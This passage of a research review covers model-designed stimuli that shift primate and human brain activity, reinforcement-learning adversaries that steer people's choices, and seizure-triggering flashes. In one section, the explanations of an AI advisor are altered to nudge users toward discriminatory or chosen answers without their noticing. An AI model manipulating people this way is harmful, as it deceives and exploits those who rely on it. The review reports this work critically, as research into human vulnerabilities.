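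1. Record how selected places in the brain respond to many ordinary pictures or sentences.
2. Fit an encoding model, which predicts those responses from the stimulus. Researchers usually take a neural network that already processes images or text and work out how to weight its internal values so that they match each recorded site.
3. Search for a stimulus that the model predicts will produce the wanted activity, either by gradient steps or by ranking a large number of existing candidates.
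4. Show the stimulus and record again.

### Early demonstrations in monkeys

Most of this work concerns the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network Reveals Coding* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) showed that a program can find images that strongly activate IT neurons even without a model of those neurons. The program used an image generator that turns lists of numbers into images. It began with 40 random textures and ranked them by how strongly neurons at a recording site fired. It then kept the ten best and produced 30 new images by mixing and mutating the numbers behind the old ones. After up to 250 rounds, firing had clearly risen in 45 of 46 experiments.

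In the same year, MIT News reported that Pouya Bashivan and other neuroscientists had used a model to design images for neurons in the middle of the visual pathway. The images made neurons at most sites fire faster than natural pictures do, but the researchers had only partial success in controlling sites independently when they respond to the same part of the scene.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, started from ordinary photographs and looked for the small change that would most alter the firing at a recording site. They refitted their model after each day of recording. Their smallest change had an L2 length of 1, which is smaller than the change made by turning one pixel from black to white, and its effect grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth. Random noise of the same length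 had a much smaller effect, as it does on classifiers.

Photographs from the category a site responded to least, altered by changes with an L2 length of 10, drove the site to an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for photographs from the category it responded to most. That length is a third of the limit that made people misname most animal pictures. The altered photographs usually did not look like the site's strongest category, so high activity at a site that responds most to faces does not mean that the monkey sees a face.

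Guo and colleagues found that IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive to computed changes as the units of an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than the units of two robust models. They had to compute the changes for the neurons using an imperfect model of them, so the neurons' true sensitivity may be higher.

### A chosen pattern across ten sites

Raising one site's activity is crude control if its neighbours' activity rises too. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues tested whether subtle changes to natural pictures could shift the activity of a group of IT sites in a chosen pattern without changing the rest of their activity. They ran six experiments in three macaques with electrodes implanted in IT. Each electrode recorded several neurons together, and a typical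 experiment used the ten or so sites that responded most reliably.

On the first day, a monkey saw 10,000 to 11,000 photographs, each twice. Overnight, the researchers fitted a robust model to the responses and used it to alter new photographs, typically 50, taking about 5,000 gradient steps for each. On the second day, they showed the monkey the originals and the altered versions in random order, about 40 times each, for a tenth of a second at a time.

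To score the result, let Δ be the list of changes in the sites' responses and û a list of the same length, scaled to length 1, that describes the wanted pattern. For n sites,

intended shift = Δ · û

side effect = |Δ − (Δ · û) û| / √(n − 1).

The second formula divides the part of the change that does not fit the pattern by the square root of the number of remaining directions, so that groups of different sizes are comparable. The search rewarded the intended shift and penalised predicted side effects above a small allowance. The unit for both is σ, the standard deviation of a site's responses to ordinary pictures, and 4σ covers nearly all of a site's normal range.

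The simplest goal was to raise one site and leave the others unchanged. In a group of seven sites, three targets responded as follows:

| Target site | Original pictures (range, spikes per second) | Altered pictures (average) | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 to 294 | 514 | 5.4σ |
| 2 | 78 to 223 | 252 | 3.8σ |
| 3 | 27 to 164 | 152 | 3.5σ |

The other sites usually stayed close to their normal responses. The altered pictures pushed the first site far beyond its normal range, but the third stayed just inside its usual range.

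In four further experiments, the researchers targeted patterns that combined several of ten sites. The intended shift averaged 2.7σ, about two and a half times the scaled side effect for a single picture. This ratio looks favorable partly because the formula divides the side effect by 3 when there are ten sites. Before that division, the total unintended change was about 3.2σ, slightly more than the intended shift, rather than 1.1σ. The unintended changes pointed in different directions for different pictures, so much of the side effect cancelled when the researchers averaged over pictures. The intended shift was then nearly five times the scaled side effect. A brain area that sums its input over a second or two might benefit from the same cancellation.

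In three of the four experiments, Gaziv and colleagues tested the eight patterns that the model predicted would be easiest to produce and the two it predicted would be hardest, so an average over randomly chosen patterns would probably be lower than 2.7σ. The model was largely right about which patterns were easier, but it overestimated both the size of the shifts and their precision. Part of the error may come from fitting the model. When the researchers replaced the monkey with a simulated one built from the same network and used far more pictures for the fitting, the ratio of intended shift to side effects was still only a fifth of the predicted value.

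Gaziv and colleagues searched their model for one fixed pattern that would shift IT activity in a chosen direction when laid over any picture. An attacker could apply such a pattern to everything a person sees, and similar patterns exist for image classifiers, but the predicted effect on IT was close to zero. Common photo-editing filters also did poorly in the model. The perturbation has to be fitted to the particular image that reaches the eye, and that image changes every time the eye moves.

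To imitate such movements, the researchers photographed 12 everyday scenes with a smartphone and cut eight sections from each. They showed the sections one after another, each for about 180 milliseconds, with gaps of 20 milliseconds. The targets were 11 patterns of activity across six sites that spelled "MIT" when plotted side by side. The letters were recognisable in the recorded activity, and the average shift was 2.9σ, compared with 3.2σ under the usual laboratory conditions.

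The monkeys kept their eyes still during this test, and the researchers knew the order of the sections in advance. For a viewer who looks around freely, a device would have to track the eyes and compute a new perturbation before each glance ended. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that fast augmented-reality glasses could eventually do this.

### Why good predictions do not guarantee control

An encoding model that predicts responses to ordinary pictures well can still be a poor guide for changing those responses. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compared an ordinary network with a robust version of the same design. Both predicted the responses of face-sensitive IT sites about equally well. They then used each model to alter ten photographs in 11 steps, from a version that should lower a site's activity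 to one that should raise it. The monkey saw the altered photographs the next day.

Across the five most reliable sites, the correlation between intended and actual activity averaged 0.855 for the robust model and 0.470 for the ordinary one. In a second monkey, the figures were 0.711 and 0.308. The robust model mostly changed the outlines of faces, while the ordinary one changed textures such as hair and fur.

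Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a larger version of the test, with five macaques and ten networks, in which the networks with adversarial training again controlled neurons most consistently. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, offer an explanation based on the linear readout. A prediction depends on w · x, the weighted sum of a picture's features, while control means moving the picture along w. If a feature hardly varies among natural pictures, a wrong weight on it barely affects predictions, but the search will still change that feature.

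Suppose that a neuron responds only to feature 1, which has a standard deviation of 1 among natural pictures, and ignores feature 2, a fine texture with a standard deviation of 0.01. If a model gives these features weights of 1 and 3, its predictions correlate with the neuron's responses at more than 0.999. But a step of length 1 along the model's weights changes feature 1 by only 1/√10, or about 0.32, because most of the step changes the texture. The model predicts a rise of √10, or about 3.2, which is ten times the neuron's actual rise.

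Wang and colleagues also report that some models whose own images fail to drive neurons can still predict which images made with other models will work. Someone designing stimuli could therefore generate candidates with one model and screen them with another.

The advantage of robust models seems to extend to people. At the Vision Sciences Society's *Theory* (2026) session, Nikolas McNeal and Apurva Ratan Murty reported on 21 encoding models fitted to functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans, which track changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Models whose preferred changes matched those of other models did better in tests on both macaque and human data, and only models above a certain level of robustness matched.

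Robust training does not make a network more brain-like in every respect. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compares how strongly networks and monkey visual areas favor one category over another on each image. Nine robust models had a correlation of 0.69 with one another but only 0.27 with the monkey visual areas, slightly lower than for ordinary networks. The robust models' advantage may be limited to small changes to natural images.

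### Sentences chosen for the language network

In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) applied the procedure to people reading. The language network is a set of areas, mainly on the left side of the brain, that respond to language in any form. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner. The researchers averaged the network's response to each sentence across the five people, then fitted a model to predict this average from the internal values of GPT2-XL, an early large language model.

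The researchers used this model to rank about 1.8 million sentences from existing texts, then selected 250 that should produce very high activity ("drive" sentences) and 250 that should produce very low activity ("suppress" sentences). Three new people read these, mixed with the original 1,000. Drive sentences produced a response 85.7 percent higher than the original sentences did, and suppress sentences produced a response 97.5 percent lower.

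Those percentages are averages over hundreds of sentences, so they don't show near-total control. The differences from the original sentences were 0.27 and 0.29 standard deviations. The correlation between predicted and measured responses to individual sentences was 0.43, so the model accounted for about 18 percent of the variation. Tuckute and colleagues estimated that scanner noise and differences between people would limit even a perfect model to a correlation of 0.62. When four other people read the sentences in blocks of one type, the response was 12.9 percent higher for drive sentences and 56.6 percent lower for suppress sentences.

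The sentences also show how little the experiment controlled. "Turin loves me not, nor will." was meant to increase brain activity, and "We were sitting on the couch." was meant to suppress it. Improbable sentences generally produced more activity, probably because they are harder to process. A strong response does not mean that the reader believes the sentence or wants to act on it, so a manipulator would gain little by producing one.

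Tuckute and colleagues also tried to build sentences by gradient steps instead of choosing existing ones. In two people, the drive sentences raised activity by 57 percent, but the suppress sentences failed to lower it. Many of the built sentences resembled lists of words, which were absent from the data used to fit the model. As with pictures, the search had reached inputs whose effects the model predicted poorly.

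The model worked on people whose brain data had not been used to fit it, so influencing the language network does not require scanning the target. This is more favourable to an attacker than any result from the monkey experiments. It may not be possible to influence other networks in the same way, because their responses are less consistent from person to person. Tuckute and colleagues estimated how consistently an area responds to the same sentence in different people, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The left language areas scored 0.56. The multiple demand network, which is active in many kinds of difficult tasks, scored 0.07 on the left and 0.27 on the right. The default mode network, which is active in inward-directed thought, scored 0.11 on the left and 0 on the right.

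A model fitted to a group cannot predict responses that the group does not share. The low scores may partly reflect the material, since six-word sentences without context give people little to think about. Low scores also do not rule out responses that are consistent within one person.

### The distance from brain activity to a person's choices

Using the method of Gaziv and colleagues on a person would first require implanting electrodes in their brain and recording for a day to fit the model. Even then, holding ten sites to a pattern would leave almost all other activity in IT uncontrolled, because IT has roughly 10 million neurons and probably at least 1,000 independent directions of activity. Scanning avoids surgery, but it averages over large numbers of neurons and requires the person to cooperate and lie still in a machine.

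Gaziv and colleagues measured only neural activity, so nobody knows whether the monkeys saw anything different or would have behaved differently. The researchers describe the perturbations as nearly imperceptible but did not test this. They suggest that many states of IT may correspond to almost the same perception. If so, an attacker could change IT activity greatly without changing what a person sees. The attack would then be hard to notice, but it might also be useless.

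IT sends signals to the prefrontal cortex, which is important for decisions, and to the amygdala, which is important for emotion. Gaziv and colleagues raise the possibility of steering those areas through IT, but they call it speculative. *NeuroVolve* (2025) searches for images using models fitted to individual people's visual cortex and amygdala. Predicting that an image will raise amygdala activity does not show that it can produce a chosen emotion, let alone a chosen act.

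Directly changing activity in the visual system can affect choices. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) used a model to choose electrical stimulation that altered monkeys' visual judgements. But this required electrodes, and the choices concerned what the monkeys saw. No experiment of this kind has used a designed image or sentence to give a person a new goal or reverse a decision the person cared about.

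### How repeatable the responses are

These experiments limit how much chaos can matter while a stimulus is driving a sensory area. The altered pictures worked the day after the researchers fitted their model. By then, the exact pattern of spikes from the first day could no longer help predict the sites' activity, but the way the sites respond to pictures had persisted. Ponce and colleagues found the same stability when they repeated their search on one neuron on different days and got similar images each time.

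In a linear model of the brain whose weights vary from moment to moment, the constant part of the weights, w₀, is therefore well above zero for these neurons. Guo and colleagues' results extend this to changes people can barely notice. Strong input also suppresses chaos in many model networks, which may be one reason the responses are so stable.

Averaging over 40 showings hides much of the variability. The researchers had also selected reliable sites, usually requiring a correlation of at least 0.3 between a site's responses to single showings of the same pictures. At that minimum, about 70 percent of the variation in a single response comes from something other than the picture. Even with that much noise, a shift of 3.5σ would make one showing of the altered picture produce a stronger response than one showing of the original about 95 percent of the time, if the noise follows a bell curve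 and does not grow with the firing rate.

This limit applies to the number of spikes in the first fifth of a second after a picture appears. The recordings do not show how long the altered activity lasts after the picture disappears, or how predictable its effects are in brain areas further from the senses, where chaos could still matter more.

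## Rewards and timing arranged to steer choices

Designed pictures can shift a neuron's firing or a quick judgement, but no experiment has shown that they can change what a person does over many minutes. Rewards are better suited to that, because people tend to repeat choices that were rewarded. Someone who decides when each reward arrives can use this tendency to steer a person without measuring anything in the brain.

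### An adversary trained on simulated players

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) turned this idea into a general method in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. Their adversary, a program, controls the rewards or stimuli in a game and tries to steer the player towards behaviour its designers chose. It learns by reinforcement learning, trying many moves and gradually favouring those that score highest. Training takes hundreds of thousands of steps, far more than live players could provide, so the researchers first built a simulated player.

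They started from records of people playing each game under ordinary conditions. To these they fitted a learner model, a small neural network that predicts a player's next action. The network keeps an internal state, x, which is a short list of numbers summarising the game so far. On each trial t it updates this state by a rule of the form

x_t = f(x_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1}, o_t),

where a is the player's previous action, r is the reward that followed it and o is what the player now sees on the screen. A final layer turns the state into a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the network until it gives the actions that people really took as high a probability as possible.

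The researchers then froze the learner model and trained the adversary against it. A closed-loop adversary receives the model's internal state before each move, so it can adapt to what the player has done. An open-loop adversary does not receive this state and follows the same plan whatever the player does. When a real person replaces the simulated player, the learner model stops making choices. The person's choices update the model's state, and the closed-loop adversary acts on that state.

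### Hiding rewards in a two-option game

In the first game, the player chooses between a left square and a right square 100 times. A smiling face means the choice earned one cent, and a sad face means it earned nothing. Before each choice, the adversary decides whether each square will pay. The adversary tries to make the player prefer one square, the target, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game. A player who always chose the same square would therefore earn 25 cents, and a player who flipped a coin would earn 25 cents on average.

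Dezfouli and colleagues trained the learner model on data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. These players chose the target 70 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent for the simulated player.

The adversary can do this because every reward it assigns counts against its budget, but the player finds a reward only by choosing the side that holds it. The adversary therefore does best to put the unwanted side's rewards on trials where the player is almost certain to choose the target. Suppose a player is 90 percent likely to choose the target on half the trials and 50 percent likely on the rest. If the adversary spreads the unwanted side's 25 rewards evenly across all trials, the player will find about 7.5 of them on average. If it puts them all on the 90 percent trials, the player will find only about 2.5. Both sides have still been assigned the same number of rewards,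 but the unwanted side looks like a poor choice to the player.

Simulated games show how the adversary creates such trials. In one, it began by rewarding the target every time. Once the player had settled on the target, the adversary used up the other side's rewards on trials when the player wouldn't see them, and rewarded the target only occasionally to save rewards for later. When the player switched sides, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Another simulated player tended to return to the target after trying the other side without reward. The adversary learned to wait for such a try and assign a reward to the other side on the next trial, when the player was unlikely to choose it.

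All of this depends on the player never learning what reward the other square would have given. If the game showed both results after every choice, the player would see the hidden rewards.

### Provoking mistakes and building trust

The second game tests self-control. On each of 350 trials, the player sees a shape and should press a key for one kind, such as an orange circle, but not for another, such as a blue triangle. Nine in ten trials require a press, so pressing becomes a habit and people tend to press by mistake on the exceptions. The adversary controlled when the exceptions came but not how many there were. It was open-loop, meaning it received no information about how the player was doing.

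After training on data from 770 people, it raised the average number of errors from 9.5 with random timing to 11.7 in a new group of 139. It spread the no-press trials over the whole game but put more of them towards the end, when players in the training data had made more such mistakes. Putting them all at the end would probably have failed, because players would have needed to stay alert only briefly.

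An increase of 2.2 errors in 350 trials is small in absolute terms, though it is a 23 percent rise. Dezfouli and colleagues excluded anyone with 32 or more errors, in both the ordinary and the adversarial condition. That removes players who weren't paying attention, but it would also remove anyone the adversary pushed over the limit, so the true effect could be somewhat larger.

In the third game, the player is an investor who receives 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and can send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the adversary, playing the trustee, decides how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a learner model to 232 people who had received random repayments, then trained two adversaries on it, one to earn as much as possible and the other to make the two players' total earnings equal.

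The selfish adversary, tested on 209 people, made generous repayments at first, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When a player invested very little early on, the adversary sometimes repaid as much as 75 percent to encourage a larger investment. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

The fair adversary, tested on 155 people, also had to build trust. A player who invests x units keeps 20 − x, and the trustee holds 3x. Repayment can equalise the round only if 3x is at least 20 − x, so the player must invest at least 5 units. If the player invests 10, the trustee holds 30 and can leave each side with 20 by returning a third. This adversary made high repayments early to raise low investments, and later repaid in proportion to what it received. It left a smaller gap in earnings than either random repayment or the selfish adversary.

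Unlike players in the squares game, the investor in the trust game sees every payment. The investor can still be exploited, because early repayments are poor evidence of what the trustee will do at the end. The fair version shows that the same method can steer people towards an outcome many of them would accept if someone explained it.

### Fitted models against simple rules

The squares game comes from a competition to test whether mathematical models steer people better than rules of thumb from psychology. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced the competition and calls the use of such models choice engineering. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place 25 rewards on each side over 100 trials, and an engineer can use a model of the player to search them for the most effective schedule. Someone without a model might follow the rule that first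 impressions count, and put the target side's rewards at the beginning and the other side's at the end.

Dan and Loewenstein first compared these approaches on a simulated player that used Q-learning, a standard model in which the player keeps a running estimate of what each option pays and usually chooses the higher one. The table gives the share of choices that went to the target:

| How the designer placed the rewards | Fixed schedule | Schedule adapted to each choice |
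|---|---|---|
| first-impressions rule | 55 percent | not applicable |
| search with the correct model of the player | 64 percent | 70 percent |
| search with a different model of the player | 53 percent | 52 percent |

The elaborate search did worse than the simple rule when it used the wrong model. Dezfouli and colleagues found a similar loss when they tested each adversary on learners it had not been trained against. An adversary trained against Q-learners got them to choose the target option 73.4 percent of the time, but managed only 58.1 percent against a learner model fitted to people. The adversary trained against that fitted model got 55.2 percent from Q-learners. These results show that a reward schedule can exploit the details of one way of learning and lose most of its effect on another. Both cross-tests used simulated players, so they do not show how the Q-learning adversary would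 have fared against real people.

The competition then tested its entries on 3,521 people. The overall winner was RaCaS (short for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), a hand-written adaptive program with no fitted model. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe it in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. The program's designers guessed that people like to feel they have worked out a pattern.

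RaCaS rewarded every second choice of the target at first, then every third, fourth and fifth, before shortening the intervals again towards the end. If the player tried the other side, the pattern stopped until the player committed to the target again. Apart from rewards left over for the final trials, RaCaS put rewards on the other side only when the target was also due to give one, which is when a player who had spotted the pattern would not switch. The 262 people who played against RaCaS chose the target 69.8 percent of the time.

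This nearly equals the 70 percent that Dezfouli and colleagues reached with a trained network, in a version of the same game with the same budget. The two results come from separate experiments, so the match is only approximate. In this game, machine learning seems to have found no way to influence choices that two researchers with a good hunch could not also find. Its advantage is that the same procedure also worked on the other two games without anyone's hunch.

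The results were closer for fixed schedules. Technion UK (2025) reported that a study led by Loewenstein had found mathematical models can influence decisions more effectively than psychological intuition. But according to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the program's designers, their best fixed schedule, also based on intuition, got about 64 percent, which was not significantly different from the best fixed schedule in the competition.

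It is less clear why RaCaS worked. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that people value regularity in itself, but the program also hid rewards on the other side, so players received more rewards per choice from the target. A player who cared only about past rewards would also have drifted towards it. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the appeal of predictability from a feeling of control or a dislike of risk.

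Players of RaCaS earned about 25 cents on average, no better than chance. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards and the rest found 24.6, mainly because leftover rewards on the unwanted side piled up near the end. Being steered therefore cost most players a few cents.

The effect is nevertheless very large for the field, at 1.16 standard deviations by Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' estimate. They cite a meta-analysis of nudges (small changes in how choices are presented) that found an average effect of only 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for unpublished failures. Most nudges act on decisions where people have habits, information and reasons of their own. Players in the squares game had none of these, and they received feedback a hundred times within a few minutes.

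### Steering described as a shift of attractors

In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues tried to describe what such an adversary changes in the player, using a two-option game and a press or no-press task. They replaced the larger learner models with networks that have only four internal units. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* reports that similarly small networks, often with just one to four units, predicted individual choices better than classical learning models did across six tasks.

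Because the network is small, researchers can also find its fixed points. If one event, such as choosing the left square and getting nothing, kept repeating, the network's preference would settle at a fixed point, which acts as an attractor for that event. George and colleagues express the preference in log-odds, where zero means indifference. For one option, the fixed point after an unrewarded choice moved from −0.24 (a probability of about 44 percent) under ordinary conditions to 1.11 (about 75 percent) under the adversary.

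George and colleagues report in a second version of the analysis that the fixed points for rewarded choices hardly moved. That fits the tactic of rewarding the target choice only occasionally. Once players expect stretches without reward, they no longer have reason to stop choosing the target when a reward is missing.

The analysis is less convincing for the press or no-press task, where the fixed point for no-press trials moved from −2.81 to 1.32. If these are the log-odds of pressing the key, the probability of a wrong press rose from 6 to 79 percent. But even if all 11.7 errors in the experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues were wrong presses, they would make up only a third of the 35 no-press trials. A fixed point is where the network would settle if the same event repeated forever, and no-press trials are too rare for a player to get there.

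George and colleagues also found that a person's fixed point under ordinary conditions predicts how susceptible they are, with a correlation of −0.60 and a slope of −0.86. If susceptibility means the distance the point moves, part of this relationship could follow from arithmetic alone. If an adversary brought everyone to the same final preference, those who started furthest from it would move the most, and the slope would be exactly −1. The 36 percent of people who resisted had started close to indifferent.

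The researchers propose auditing companies by fitting such a network to each user's records and looking for fixed points that have drifted outside the normal range. This would detect a change in habits, but an auditor would still have to show that a reward schedule caused it.

### Explanations altered to shift a decision

A model of human choices can also be used to change the information people see instead of their rewards. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) studied people who make decisions with advice from an AI system. The system recommends an answer and explains it by scoring how strongly each piece of information counted for or against the recommendation. Li and Yin changed these scores but not the recommendations.

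Li and Yin first collected decisions from 272 people on four tasks: guessing whether someone earns more than $50,000, predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, judging whether a text is biased, and judging whether a text is toxic. A small neural network fitted to each task predicted people's answers with 65 to 79 percent accuracy. Li and Yin then started from random scores for the explanation and adjusted them by gradient steps until the network predicted the answer they wanted. This is the same kind of search that finds adversarial images, with a model of people's decisions in place of an image classifier. The scores still had to add up in favour of the AI's recommendation, so that the explanation would not contradict it.

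In the harmful version, Li and Yin altered the explanations to push people toward discriminatory judgments, such as that men earn more than $50,000 and women less, or that Black defendants will reoffend and white ones will not. On each of four tasks, they measured the gap between the groups in false positives (such as wrongly predicting that someone will reoffend) and in false negatives. People who saw the altered explanations had a clearly larger gap than people who saw explanations from two standard methods in three of the eight comparisons: false positives on the income and reoffending tasks, and false negatives on the text bias task. The difference in false positives on the toxicity task was borderline.

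In the helpful version, Li and Yin used the explanations to steer people toward the answer most likely to be right, which they estimated by combining human and AI judgements. People's accuracy improved on every task except toxicity, where they were already right more than 80 percent of the time.

People rated the altered explanations as no less transparent, useful or trustworthy than the standard ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice the manipulation. The ratings support this for people with no reason to be suspicious, but the researchers did not ask anyone to pick out the false explanations, which would have been a harder test of whether the manipulation goes unnoticed. The altered explanations misled people in an ordinary way, by giving false reasons for the advice. The researchers used the model to work out which false reasons would have the most effect.

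### When people behave unlike the learner model

A model of a learner is reliable only for situations like those in its data. Dezfouli and colleagues trained theirs on people who faced no adversary, but an effective adversary creates unusual situations, such as a long run of rewards on one side followed by a period without any. The model must then extrapolate, and the adversary may exploit the model's errors, as a search for images can. The researchers kept their networks small partly to limit this problem.

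The rate fell from 76.4 percent in simulation to 70 percent with people. Measured from the 50 percent expected by chance, about three quarters of the effect carried over. When the researchers used Q-learning players for both training and testing, almost none of the effect was lost (73.8 against 73.4 percent). Extrapolation is one possible reason for the loss with people. Dezfouli and colleagues also point out that the people who supplied the training data may have differed from those tested.

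As with models of the brain, predicting people's choices well does not guarantee the ability to control them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), which evaluates a model called Centaur as a stand-in for human participants, illustrates this with a much simpler model that mostly repeats its previous choice. In a game where the better of two options changes from time to time, this model predicts people's next choices reasonably well because people often stay with an option. But when the model plays the game on its own, it does not behave like a person. Rewards have no effect on its choices, so an adversary trained on it would learn nothing about how rewards affect people's choices.

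If people don't respond as intended, Dezfouli and colleagues suggest adding the responses to the data, refitting the model, training a new adversary and trying again. They expect this to work in most cases but have not proved it. A company that already runs a game or a shop could routinely repeat this cycle.

The tasks would be unrealistic even with better data. Participants received 40 cents for taking part and could win a few dozen more cents in the squares game. They had no earlier preference between the squares and no other source of information, so their decisions were close, and close decisions are the easiest to influence. The results provide little evidence about whether a reward schedule could change someone's vote or career, where each choice is rare and the consequences come late.

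### Why feedback works on unpredictable people

These adversaries only have to shift the odds of a player's choices, not predict any single choice, and feedback keeps their estimate of those odds up to date. A fixed schedule places its hidden rewards where a typical player would miss them. A player who strays from the target early may find several of them, and the schedule won't adjust. A closed-loop adversary detects the first stray choice, delays the hidden rewards and rewards the target until the player returns to it. Frequent correction limits drift here, as it does in the control of chaotic systems. The adversary has time to respond because a player's memory of which side has been rewarded lasts over many trials.

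In the competition, the two versions of RaCaS beat the best fixed schedule by roughly 5 percentage points. A fixed schedule could therefore produce most of the 20-point effect without any feedback, probably because people's first reactions to rewards are fairly similar.

Even with feedback, individual results varied widely. The effect size that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report implies that players' scores had a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. If every player had a steady 70 percent chance of choosing the target, the standard deviation would be less than 5 points. The rest must come from differences between players, or from early luck that the game then reinforced. A player who finds a few rewards on the non-target side has good reason to keep choosing it. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one player in eight chose the target less than half the time.

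A closed-loop adversary can also influence a player only while the player keeps playing. The squares game ended after the hundredth choice, so it is unknown whether players would still have favoured the target an hour later, or in a game that somebody else controlled.

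## Stimuli and techniques that exploit known human weaknesses

People found many ways to influence one another long before anyone could compute an adversarial input, some by accident and others through practice or psychology experiments. Several have much larger effects than the altered photographs and reward schedules that researchers have computed. Their usefulness to a manipulator depends on how many people respond, how long the effect lasts and whether it produces the specific act the manipulator wants.

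### Flashing images and seizures

On 16 December 1997, a scene in the cartoon *Pokémon* sent 685 children in Japan to hospital. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* (Jordan and Vanderheiden, 2024) identifies the trigger as large red and blue areas that alternated 12 times a second. The two colours differed in brightness by only 25 candelas per square metre, an eighth of the maximum screen brightness that most safety guidelines assume. Colour made up for this small difference because deep red light excites one of the eye's three types of colour-sensitive cell without exciting the other two, whose signals would normally restrain the response. Researchers later examined the home televisions of 13 photosensitive children and found that the sets of those who had seizures during the episode gave off more deep red light.

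A seizure of this kind requires both a strong response in the visual cortex and neurons that fire in step. *Visually sensitive seizures* (Fisher, Acharya and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drifting stripes, which cause discomfort and a strong response but no seizures, presumably because they do not synchronise the neurons. Flashes do synchronise them, and a larger flashing area involves more of the cortex. Fisher and colleagues report that 3 to 60 flashes a second can trigger seizures, with the greatest risk between 15 and 20.

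About 1 person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy. It is most common between the ages of 8 and 25, and many of those at risk do not know it until their first seizure. According to *The human photosensitive epilepsy model for clinical proof‐of‐principle trials*, flashes evoke abnormal brain activity in these patients repeatedly and reproducibly, so researchers can use this response to test new drugs. Even if seizure activity is chaotic once it begins, it need not be hard to trigger.

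The *Pokémon* figures also include many people who did not have seizures. An official report found that more than 10 percent of viewers had symptoms such as headache and dizziness. In *Pokémon Contagion*, Radford and Bartholomew argue that most of the roughly 12,000 reported illnesses were mass psychogenic illness, meaning real symptoms spread through anxiety, here after dramatic news reports. That is plausible for the later and milder cases, but it cannot explain the first ones, because television news did not report the seizures until about three hours after the broadcast. Flashing images can also cause dizziness and eye pain without a seizure, so they may have directly caused some of the milder cases.

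Britain already had broadcasting rules, which it had introduced after a 1993 noodle advertisement caused seizures in at least three people. After the *Pokémon* episode, regulators added red flashes to the list of risks. Most current guidelines treat a sequence as hazardous only if it breaks three limits together:

- more than 3 flashes within one second
- a brightness change of at least 20 candelas per square metre, or a change to or from a deep red
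- a flashing area larger than a quarter of the screen

Jordan and Vanderheiden describe a model of how well such limits protect people who would respond to the most provocative flicker on a 60-inch television. Of these people, 7 percent would still be at risk if broadcasters followed only the brightness limit, and 39 percent if they followed only the area limit. With all the limits in place, 0.1 percent would remain at risk. The model treats the limits as independent, so the shares multiply. The brightness and area limits together would leave 2.7 percent at risk (0.07 × 0.39), which implies that the flash rate limit alone would leave about 4 percent. Experiments have mostly varied one factor at a time, so the assumption of independence is largely untested.

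*Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* notes that seizures from television became less common in Japan after the rules came in, but the rules cover only broadcasts. The article also describes two children whose seizures came from a toy pen with a flashing red light. Some static stripes can also be dangerous, and *Visually-provoked seizures* (Fisher, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) advises designers to avoid them, along with bright flashes at 10 to 20 per second.

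Some people have used this weakness deliberately. In 2008, attackers posted flashing animations on forums run by the Epilepsy Foundation, an American charity. In 2016, someone sent a flashing image with a threatening message to a journalist known to have epilepsy, who then had a seizure. Looking away does not always help, because a person needs at least 160 milliseconds to react, and a video at 60 frames a second shows nine frames in that time.

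These attacks show that an image on an ordinary screen can overwhelm the brain of a person with this sensitivity. They are untargeted, meaning they don't produce a belief or action chosen by the attacker. No known image affects people without the sensitivity as severely.

### Visual illusions

Illusions work on far more people. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length appear unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point inward on one line and outward on the other. Amir and Firestone (2025) stress in *Is visual perception WEIRD?* that the effect persists even when people know about it, so someone who has just measured the lines still sees one as longer.

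Researchers disagree about how widely the illusion occurs across cultures. Studies from the 1960s reported that it was weak or absent in some societies, and a popular explanation was that people learn it from rooms and buildings with square corners. Amir and Firestone reply that the illusion also occurs in animals, in touch, and in people born blind who later gain sight. They add that the older field studies contradict one another. In 1905, the anthropologist W.H.R. Rivers found the strongest effect among two peoples of the Indian jungle, stronger than among the English. This evidence makes it unlikely that square-cornered surroundings create the illusion, but culture may still affect its strength. Other researchers still report large differences between urban and rural viewers on several illusions.

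Wincza, Hartley and colleagues (2025), in *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions*, asked 107 students and 44 experts in reading medical images which of two shapes was larger or longer. In most trials, the illusion favoured the wrong answer. One test used the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks larger among small circles than among large ones. The two central circles differed in size by 2 to 18 percent, and people can detect a 2 percent difference when the surroundings aren't misleading. The students answered correctly on only 29 percent of the misleading trials.

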